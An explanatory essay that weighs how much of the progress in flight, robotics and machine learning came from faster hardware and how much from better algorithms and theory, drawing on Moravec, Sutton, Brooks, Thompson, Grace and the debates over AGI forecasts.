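# Moore's law, algorithms and theory: what drove progress in flight, robotics and machine learning

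## What is being compared, and how the shares are counted

Computers have become enormously faster since the 1960s, and aircraft design, robotics and machine learning have advanced over the same period. Researchers disagree about how much of this progress came from faster computers and how much came from better algorithms (the step-by-step procedures a program follows), mathematical understanding and better programming tools.

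J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence who was then president of the Foresight Institute, encountered the disagreement in 2009 when he visited the robotics laboratory Willow Garage. The institute's *Moore's Law and Robotics* (2009) describes his visit. Staff told him that software was the bottleneck. They never debated whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot, because another person was so clearly worth more. But Hall also heard about a module for vision and range-finding that took 13 seconds per frame on a standard processor and ran at 60 frames per second on a graphics chip, about 780 times faster. The faster version picked out no more detail and recognized no more objects, but it took the robot from much slower than human sight to somewhat faster, which matters a good deal for a machine that has to react to people walking past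 it.

Hall thought that in many fields algorithms had contributed about as much as raw processing power. He gave no figures and called this a personal take.

Both chips in the 780-fold comparison seem to have been current products, so the difference between them came from how their designers had arranged the transistors, not from years of waiting for more of them. Some of the speed-up may also have come from programming. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) re-examined claims that graphics chips ran certain programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than standard processors. The team carefully tuned 14 small core computations for both kinds of chip and found that the graphics chip was on average 2.5 times faster. They worked at Intel, which sold the standard processors, so they had a stake in the result. But comparing well-tuned code on one chip with careless code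 on another measures the programmers' work as well as the chips, and Hall does not report how carefully the slow version was tuned.

### The quantities

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* adds that this happens "with minimal rise in cost", and stresses that it is not a law of nature. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that the 1965 graph was based on four real data points and counted all components, not just transistors. Other "Moore's laws" soon followed for the speed of circuits, the size of memory chips and the capacity of disks. Brooks objects in particular to charts that extend the exponential curve by switching to calculations per dollar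 and, at the end, to graphics chips, because in his view the growth they show is real but is growth in something else.

The distinction matters more now that Moore's law is slowing, as Koomey (2026) shows in *What's next for computing?* using transistor counts for standard processors from 1975 to 2025. Intel maintains that new materials and new ways of packaging chips are sustaining the pace.

More transistors do not by themselves make a faster computer. The US president's science advisers pointed out in their 2010 report *Designing a Digital Future* that someone also has to invent processor designs that use the extra transistors, along with the design tools, system software and programming languages that go with them.

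Price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a given sum of money buys, is a closer measure of what a user gets. The Our World in Data chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts for inflation, but counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, and uses the theoretical peak speed at one standard numerical precision. On a different measure, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in price-performance for AI chips at 49% a year since 2023. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

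Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By Epoch AI's count, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, far faster than price-performance. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. Growth in training compute therefore partly reflects higher spending and is not a measure of Moore's law.

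*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. As a simple measure, it uses the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

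To compare algorithms with hardware, researchers convert an algorithm's benefit into hardware terms. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which computation would have to grow to match the benefit of the better algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's gain as *f*(*C*) if the method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to do as well as the old method did with *C*. The gain is a function of *C* because it may differ between small and large amounts of computation.

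Software tools are the compilers, libraries, simulators and programming languages that let people build programs faster or make better use of a chip. Theoretical insight is mathematical understanding that lets people work out what will work and why in advance, rather than by trial and error. One example is the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For *n* samples, the direct calculation takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², while the fast version's is proportional to *n* log *n*. A mathematician can prove that the two give the same answer, and calculate the saving, before running either on a computer.

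### Three meanings of "Moore's law alone"

People who credit progress to Moore's law alone may mean that faster hardware was sufficient, that it was necessary, or that it was the largest of several factors. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

If hardware was sufficient, the old methods would have succeeded once the machines were fast enough. One commenter on Hall's post said outright that the coming increases in computation "will cure all problems with AI and robotics." Another replied that a pocket calculator has the raw processing power of the Apollo spacecraft and does not routinely fly to the Moon. The natural way to settle such a dispute is a cross-era test, which runs the old software on a new machine. Willow Garage's module comes close to such a test, and its result depends on the goal, because more speed was enough to reach real time but did not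 improve recognition.

The claim that hardware was necessary is weaker than the claim that it was sufficient, and much easier to defend. An article in Communications of the ACM recalls a once-dominant belief in AI laboratories that software was sufficient, so that with the right program a computer running one million instructions per second could match any human skill. Reasoning and game-playing programs made this belief look defensible into the 1970s. Vision researchers knew it was wrong, because even with the best programs of the day a single image filled the memory and serious analysis took hours. Faster machines existed, but their price-performance was too poor for mobile robots. A supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour, while a robot's computer could at best replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour.

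Showing that hardware was necessary does little to establish how much credit it deserves, since good software may have been just as necessary. A car needs both an engine and wheels, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the driving each one does. Only the third claim, that hardware was the largest factor, involves percentages, and calculating them requires a rule for dividing up the gain.

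### Log shares

If machines become 100 times faster and software becomes 10 times more efficient, the two gains multiply to 1,000-fold. A job that once took 1,000 hours then takes one.

If we split this gain by how much speed each step adds, the shares depend on which step comes first. Set the starting speed at 1. If the new machines come first, they raise speed from 1 to 100, a gain of 99, and the new software then raises it from 100 to 1,000, a gain of 900, or about nine tenths of the total. If the new software comes first, it raises speed from 1 to 10, a gain of only 9, and the machines add the other 990.

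| Method of counting | Machines (100×) | Software (10×) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gains in speed, machines first | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Raw gains in speed, software first | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Logarithms, either order | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first two rows describe the same machines and software and differ only in which factor is counted first. The factor counted second gets the credit for multiplying the gains from the first. Counting hours saved instead of speed gained reverses this bias. The first factor then gets nearly all the credit, because it removes most of the 1,000 hours and leaves few for the second to remove.

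Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. On a base-10 scale, the machines' factor of 100 counts as 2, the software's factor of 10 counts as 1, and the total of 1,000 counts as 3. The machines' log share is therefore two thirds and the software's is one third, whichever came first. Counting doublings gives the same shares. The machines contributed about 6.6 doublings and the software about 3.3, and a doubling counts the same wherever it falls in the sequence.

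Moore did a calculation of this kind on his own law in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), where he tried to explain why the most complex chips had gained about 65,000-fold in components since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Multiplied together, these make 640, which left a factor of about 100 that he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness". The log shares are roughly 27% for chip area, 31% for finer lines and 42% for cleverness, which agrees with Moore's remark that cleverness had been the most important contribution. Counting raw gains instead would have credited cleverness with 99% of the increase if it came last and less than 1% if it came first. Moore also thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The "hardware" side of the comparison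 therefore already includes a lot of human ingenuity.

The same arithmetic is often done in reverse, by dividing the total improvement by the contributions of other factors and attributing the rest to algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then narrowed the comparison to openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year, which it attributed to algorithms. The weakness of this method is that any overlooked cause of cheaper models is also counted as algorithmic progress.

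Log shares are reliable only if the factors multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption on a set of improvements to language models in their study of the origin of algorithmic progress. They measured the improvements one at a time, and multiplying the results predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over an older type of network. When they put all the improvements into one model, the gain was 7.9 times. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, and dividing credit among overlapping improvements requires judgment. One option is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every possible order. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* because the factors in their model did not combine in a simple way. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on the scale.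 In the example above, the Shapley method gives the machines about 55% and the software 45% when applied to raw speeds, but it reproduces the log shares of two thirds and one third when applied to logarithms.

### What the shares leave out

Some methods make calculations possible that no affordable hardware speed-up would. For a signal of about a billion samples, the fast Fourier transform needs roughly 36 million times fewer steps than the direct calculation, ignoring constant factors. A machine that doubled in speed every two years would take 50 years to make up the difference. One can still calculate a compute-equivalent gain for such a method, but nobody could have bought that much extra computing power.

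In other cases there is no number. Hall's example is Hans Moravec's grid method for robot navigation, which replaced efficient but brittle symbolic programs with robust ones that relied on brute-force computation. On an easy route, the new method was less efficient than the old one. On a hard route, a faster computer would only have made the brittle program fail sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates algorithmic advances that save computation from those that enable "qualitatively new capabilities". Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues concede that their measure misses techniques such as instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and makes it more useful without reducing the computation needed for its initial training. The presidential advisers had met the same difficulty with speech recognition, translation and chess, where they judged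 the improvement to be as much in quality as in running time.

The other limit is that a log share reflects only a factor's own multiplier, even if that factor also helped produce another. Faster machines may let researchers find better algorithms, and chip designers need good design software to lay out billions of transistors. Suppose the tenfold software gain in the example came from experiments that only the new machines could run. The whole 1,000-fold improvement would then depend on the machines, but their log share would still be two thirds.

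## The case that computing power did most of the work

People who credit computing power with most of the progress rely mainly on timing and rarely calculate log shares. They argue that methods that had worked poorly for decades began to work well soon after fast enough machines became affordable.

### Moravec's estimate

The roboticist Hans Moravec was among the vision researchers who concluded in the early 1970s that their computers were far too slow. But his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

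Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. The human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected computers of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

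Moravec's estimate assumes very efficient software. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The figure is instead for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and nobody had written such programs for most of the brain. He also checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent reason to expect a thirtieth rather than a tenth or a thousandth.

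His historical evidence is better. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories had started with the largest machines, then moved to cheaper and cheaper ones as budgets tightened and research groups multiplied. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars across the country. Chess was an exception to the earlier stagnation because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs rose from very poor play to world champion level in forty years.

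This comes close to a natural experiment, in which progress was fast only where the computers got faster. But chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, so it had more talent as well as more computing power. Moravec himself credits its success to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, and careful tuning, but "especially" to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

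### The Bitter Lesson

Moravec had also noticed that faster machines favored programs that learn. The best vision programs at 1 MIPS were finely crafted by hand, but programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable settings that learning set them better than programmers could. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), made this shift toward learning central to his argument.

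In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective "by a large margin". He gave Moore's law as the ultimate reason, but he used the term to mean the falling cost per unit of computation, or price-performance.

Sutton's explanation is that the available computation hardly changes over the few years of a research project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may get in the way, because it makes programs more complicated and less able to use extra computation. Meanwhile computation becomes far cheaper, and the breakthrough comes from researchers who scaled up search or learning instead. Sutton saw no reason in principle why knowledge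 and computation should conflict, but researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they grow attached to their approach.

He gave four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov. The same happened in Go 20 years later, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then replaced them with neural networks that learn their own.

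Sutton offers no measurements, and he chose cases that fit his claim. More important for dividing up the credit, his claim is partly about algorithms. He favors deep search, self-play and statistical speech models because these algorithms can put more computation to use. Their improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation. Such a method may be worth nothing on a slow machine, but on a fast one it may outperform the older method by more than any affordable speed-up could make up for. The old speech programs would not have caught up on new computers, by Sutton's account, and the statistical ones would have done little on much slower machines. This supports the claim that hardware was necessary but counts against the claim that it was sufficient.

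### Brooks's reply and Sutton's later views

In *A Better Lesson*, published about a week later, Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity was still as important as before, but was now applied in places that Sutton did not count. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard method for labeling images. Its designers built in the principle that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that if a network had to learn this for itself, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also had to choose a suitable network for most problems and to assemble and label the training data, which he regarded as another way of building in knowledge.

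Sutton's essay mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks retain, so he and Brooks agree that the networks use it but disagree about how much that matters. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested reconciling the two views by saying that useful built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, although it is not at all obvious how to find such knowledge.

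Brooks also objected that computation was taking too much money and energy. Moore's law was slowing, only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for the human brain. These are reasons to doubt that the pattern Sutton described will last, but they do not show that he misread the past.

Sutton has since said something close to Brooks's main point. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that nothing in the standard training procedure makes a network handle new situations well. When a network does, he said, "the researchers did it," by trying different designs until they found one that worked.

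Many people cite his essay to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton is ambivalent about them. He told Patel that they clearly exploit massive computation, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but that in practice it always had been. So far no such system has displaced language models. Sutton also described the lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that might not hold for the next 70.

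In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He said the lesson had never been an argument against sophisticated methods: "You need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build programs that keep learning while in use. Existing networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new examples one at a time. Javed called this "absolutely an algorithmic gap", and the two propose to close it by giving each connection in the network its own learning rate and by regularly adding new random units. They have a commercial interest in this view, but Sutton, who made the best-known argument for computation, now thinks that a missing algorithm is holding the field back.

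### Measurements from five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to put numbers on the role of computing power. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape) and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line,

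performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power),

in which *b* is the improvement that goes with ten times as much computing power. They also reported R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Data points | Change with 10× computing power | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | error about ⅓ °F smaller | 73–94% |
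| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | +43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% |
| Protein folding | 5 | +6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

The last two rows are based on little data. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to work out the computing power. For oil, the team planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. Drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out, so the team first removed the time trend from BP's results. The 85% therefore applies only to the remaining variation.

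In every field, each equal gain in performance came with multiplying computing power by the same factor. Steady progress therefore required exponential growth in computing power, which increased by between 38% a year in chess and 145% a year in protein folding. The reasons are partly mathematical. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

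For the two games, however, the pattern also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo, the rating system used in chess, is logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of about ten to one. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, so the benefit of ten times the computation looks larger when measured by odds. Degrees of forecast error and the share of successful wells are not logarithmic measures, so this qualification does not apply to them.

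### Two quantities that rise together

A high R² does not show that computing power caused the improvement. Suppose performance depends on both computing power and the quality of the algorithms:

*P* = α*C* + β*A*,

where *C* is the logarithm of computing power and *A* measures the algorithms. If *C* rises by *c* a year and *A* by *a* a year, both at a steady rate, then *A* equals (*a*/*c*)*C* plus a constant. A regression of *P* on *C* alone will then find a slope of α + β*a*/*c* and an R² of 100%. It would find a perfect fit even if α were zero and the machines had contributed nothing. For chess, Thompson and colleagues treat the unexplained 12% as the part that includes algorithmic progress independent of computing power, but any such progress that arrived steadily would be hidden in the other 88%.

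The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether performance rose more when computing power rose more. When Thompson and colleagues do this in an appendix, R² falls from 88% to 3% for chess, from 49% to 24% for Go and from 85% to 18% for oil. For forecasts three days ahead it falls from 94% to 37%, and for longer forecasts the relationship is no longer statistically significant. The relationship persists for protein folding, but with only four data points. The estimated effects also shrink, from 242 Elo points to 93 in chess, though only from 246 to 209 in Go.

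These low figures mean that the shared upward trend accounts for much of the high figures. They do not show that computing power was unimportant, because changes from one result to the next are noisy. The test also misses any benefit that takes time to appear, such as one that depends on programmers spending a few years adapting to a new machine.

To show that computing power causes improvement, the team relies mainly on experiments by engineers. Before buying a new computer, the US weather agency NOAA can let its existing model run for longer than the forecasting schedule allows and see whether the forecast improves. Thompson told MIT News that NOAA's accuracy also jumps when it installs a bigger machine. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it does not show how much of fifty years of improvement came from computing power.

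One of the paper's checks suggests that the main regression may overstate the effect of computing power. The group behind Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that runs on volunteers' computers, gave the same software increasing amounts of computing power. For the hardest proteins, Thompson and colleagues report a gain of 3% for each tenfold increase, and their table of coefficients implies even less. The main regression, which covers the same kind of problem, gives 6.7 points. Much of the difference may come from better methods that arrived alongside bigger computers, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, although Rosetta may also use extra computation less effectively.

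The team's 49 to 94% is a share for computers and the software written to exploit them, much the same combination that Sutton recommends. The researchers do not really claim to have isolated the hardware. In their conclusion, they credit "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)", and Thompson told MIT News that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of faster machines. Separating hardware from software requires data in which one changes without the other, such as the cross-era tests that chess enthusiasts have run.

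### Computation as the bottleneck

Matthew Barnett argues more modestly in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that computation has been the scarcest input to AI. He argues that data is less of a constraint. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, and developers who use computation efficiently increase both at about the same rate. A hundred times more computation therefore requires only about ten times more text.

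Algorithms are harder to dismiss as a cause of progress, because in several fields they have improved about as fast as hardware. Barnett argues that the similar rates are themselves evidence for the importance of computing power. If new algorithms came mainly from theoretical insight, there would be no particular reason for the two rates to match. They would match if many algorithms become useful only on faster machines, or if finding good ones takes a lot of computation for experiments. In either case, better hardware would be driving the progress in algorithms too. Barnett calls this conclusion speculative and recommends adopting it "only tentatively".

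In a forum discussion of the article, a critic compared this to saying that flight was about engine power rather than theory. Airplanes appeared soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, but the Wright brothers beat rivals who had emphasized the engine more. The critic also suggested that a third factor, such as how fast researchers learn and communicate, might determine how quickly both hardware and algorithms improve. Barnett found this somewhat plausible, but asked why other technologies that depend on the same factor had not advanced as quickly. He agreed that progress requires both theory and computation, but maintained that computation is the crucial bottleneck in practice, because the theories behind deep learning are fairly shallow and most progress seems to come from tinkering, scaling up and writing more efficient code.

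If Barnett is right, the price of computation determines when progress happens, even in a field where algorithms account for half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

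## The case that algorithms and theory did as much or more

In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Their best-known example was a production-planning problem that had become about 43 million times faster to solve in 15 years. People who hold this view agree that machines got much faster, but they argue that a better method gets far more useful work out of the same machine, and that in many fields methods have improved at least as fast as chips. Because one planning problem cannot show how common such gains are, researchers have looked at wider collections of algorithms.

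### Six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered data for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She used the past progress of algorithms to gauge how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended mainly on its algorithms. Where tests had run on fixed hardware, she could measure software progress directly. Elsewhere she estimated total progress and subtracted her estimate of hardware's contribution.

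Her domains include Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true) and mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers).

| Domain | Progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | roughly 10% less time per problem each year | nearly all (similar hardware throughout) |
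| Games: chess | about 50 Elo points a year over four decades | about half |
| Games: Go | about one handicap stone a year over three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades | unclear, as the computation used grew 10,000-fold |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubled every year | nearly all (modern hardware throughout) |
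| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | not separated |

Overall, Grace estimated that the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Algorithms would therefore account for between a third and a half of the combined improvement on a log scale. The upper end of this range supports the claim that algorithms did as much as hardware, but not that they did more.

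The range is rough. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, mixed integer programming improved twice as fast as hardware, and satisfiability, at 10% a year, improved less than a third as fast as hardware. Grace's detailed tables show faster progress on satisfiability than her summary does. In the tables, solving time fell by 12 to 29% a year, depending on the type of problem, which would be about 40 to 100% of the hardware rate.

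In chess, it is hard to tell how much of the progress remains once the contribution of hardware is subtracted. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating jumped. The average program gained 120 points from the new computers, which had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system. After allowing for the cores and the operating system, Grace estimated that doubling the processor speed added 0 to 30 points, while the folklore figure on chess forums was 60. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would account for 0 to 30 of the 50 points gained each year across these estimates.

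Grace also warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. The physics figures came from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. For satisfiability, one researcher had picked problems to illustrate fast progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, on hardware that Grace could not identify. Progress was much slower in the field's regular competitions, whose organizers chose the problems without knowing how the programs would do. The survey is also old. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that its summary of the findings leaves out everything after 2013 and that machine learning has sped up since.

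In the competitions, solving times fell faster for harder problems. Industrial and handcrafted problems that had taken under a second took 9% less time each year, while those that had taken over 100 seconds took 24% less each year.

### 113 families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a similar dependence on difficulty in a much larger survey. They objected that the science advisers' claim rested on a single type of program, and they reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to see whether it held generally. Thompson also led the study of computing power in five fields, so he has supplied evidence to both sides.

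They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps rises more slowly with the size of the problem, *n*, than the old algorithm's. They measured the size of an improvement by dividing the number of steps the old algorithm needs by the number the new one needs. For hardware, they used a standard benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017.

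Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponentially more steps as the problem grew and a later one did not. How many families outpaced hardware depended on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (*n*) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
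|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The advisers were right about some problems, but even at a billion items, most families of textbook algorithms improved more slowly than hardware. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

One of the families shows why size matters so much. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers, which is useful in genetics, among other fields. The obvious method, the first solution from 1977, tries every start and end point and adds up the numbers in between, which takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. In 1982, Kadane found a method that goes through the list only once, so the number of steps is proportional to *n*. At each number, it keeps the best sum of a stretch ending there, either by extending the previous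 stretch or, if that stretch has a negative sum, by starting a new one.

Suppose the old method runs on a machine that is *S* times faster. Ignoring constant factors, it takes time *n*³/*S*, while the new method takes time *n* on the old machine. The new method is faster whenever *n*² is greater than *S*, so for any *S* it is faster on long enough lists. If *S* is a million, it is faster on lists of more than 1,000 numbers. If each step of the new method took ten times as long, that threshold would be only about three times higher.

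For a list of ten numbers, the new method is 100 times faster, a gain that would take about 13 years to get from hardware that doubles in speed every two years. For a million numbers, it is a trillion times faster, which would take about 80 years of the same hardware progress. At a billion steps a second, the old method would need over 30 years to process the million numbers, and the new one would need a thousandth of a second.

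Ignoring constant factors could overstate the gains from algorithms. For instance, the matrix multiplication algorithms whose savings grow fastest have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. But when they reconstructed the actual number of steps for 65% of the algorithm families, they found almost the same improvements, so matrix multiplication seems to be an exception.

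A more serious limit for AI is that the survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. It leaves out approximate methods, including most of what people use to recognize images or produce text. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but their survey did not test this. They also measured which algorithms researchers had discovered, which may differ from the ones programmers were using.

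### Changes of method

Both surveys compare methods for tasks that computers could already do, at least slowly. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which nobody yet knew how to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that published Grace's survey, argues against forecasts of AGI that start from the amount of computation in the brain.

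He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building a mind, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend. The computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible once the available computing power is enough. Forecasters therefore can't work out the date from the growth in computing power alone.

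Yudkowsky thought that knowing how much computation the brain uses doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use computation too differently. The same is true of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

His historical evidence is that each new method has used computation in a new way. Early chess programs used it to search through moves. In 2007 the leading entry in a contest to predict film ratings for Netflix combined 107 separate models, because researchers had no standard way to get better results from one much larger model. A few years later they learned to train deep neural networks, which could use far more computation, most of it during training. Someone in 1988 with a perfect forecast of computer speeds would still not have foreseen this change.

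Yudkowsky also tried to test a rival forecast against the past. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy had put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that this rate, applied to earlier years, implies that researchers using 2006 methods could have reached professional strength at Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation used by AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program. Yudkowsky found this absurd, but he ran no experiment and conceded that he could not predict how the forecasters would answer.

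He portrays Moravec as predicting AGI around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain, which is probably unfair. Commenters pointed out that in his 1988 book *Mind Children* Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed only by 2030, and they read him as expecting human-level machines later than 2010.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with later events. She had been close on spending and the price of computation, but she had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.3-fold a year, and it grew about threefold. Alexander considers this the main reason her forecast now looks some 20 years too late. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late and that it depended on a quantity Cotra could not estimate well. But he had also expected changes of method that no steady rate could capture, and Alexander sees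 none so far. Correcting one number would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such forecasting methods never work.

### Replies from forecasters

The most popular comment on Yudkowsky's post, by the researcher Carl Shulman, defended the importance of computing power. Shulman wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labor applied to AI had grown by only a few. He thought a forecast should also include labor and time, but that computing power deserved "pride of place" because it was the input that had changed most.

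Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that labor is the wrong thing to compare, because a constant number of researchers will still keep finding better algorithms. Labor therefore affects how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are at a given moment. She asked whether any affordable amount of computation would let older search methods match AlphaGo, or let chatbots in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA match GPT-3.

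Mark Xu suggested an answer that still gives hardware most of the credit. He proposed that each algorithm works well over a certain range of computing power and gains little beyond it. A new algorithm may be only modestly better than its predecessor within the old range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving on larger machines, and Xu would count that further improvement as hardware progress.

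The credit each factor gets depends on the accounting rule chosen. Suppose that new machines or new software alone would add 1 point to a program's performance, but both together would add 10. Xu's rule gives hardware 9 of the 10 points. Counting the machines first gives software 9, and the Shapley value gives each of them 5. Taking logarithms does not resolve the disagreement in this example, because the two factors no longer simply multiply. Kosoy also doubted that performance would keep rising smoothly with computing power across very different algorithms, as Xu's picture requires.

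Charlie Steiner objected to Shulman's argument on the grounds that a fixed chess program's strength rises only with the logarithm of its computing power, so a huge fall in the price of computation may produce a modest gain in play. If acting in the real world is similar, rapid growth in computing power does not show that it was the main cause of progress. This is a good objection to comparing the raw growth of inputs, but it does not affect log shares, which put algorithms and hardware on the same scale. Shulman also had such comparisons in mind, including chess experiments with old and new software, and thought they tended to favor hardware.

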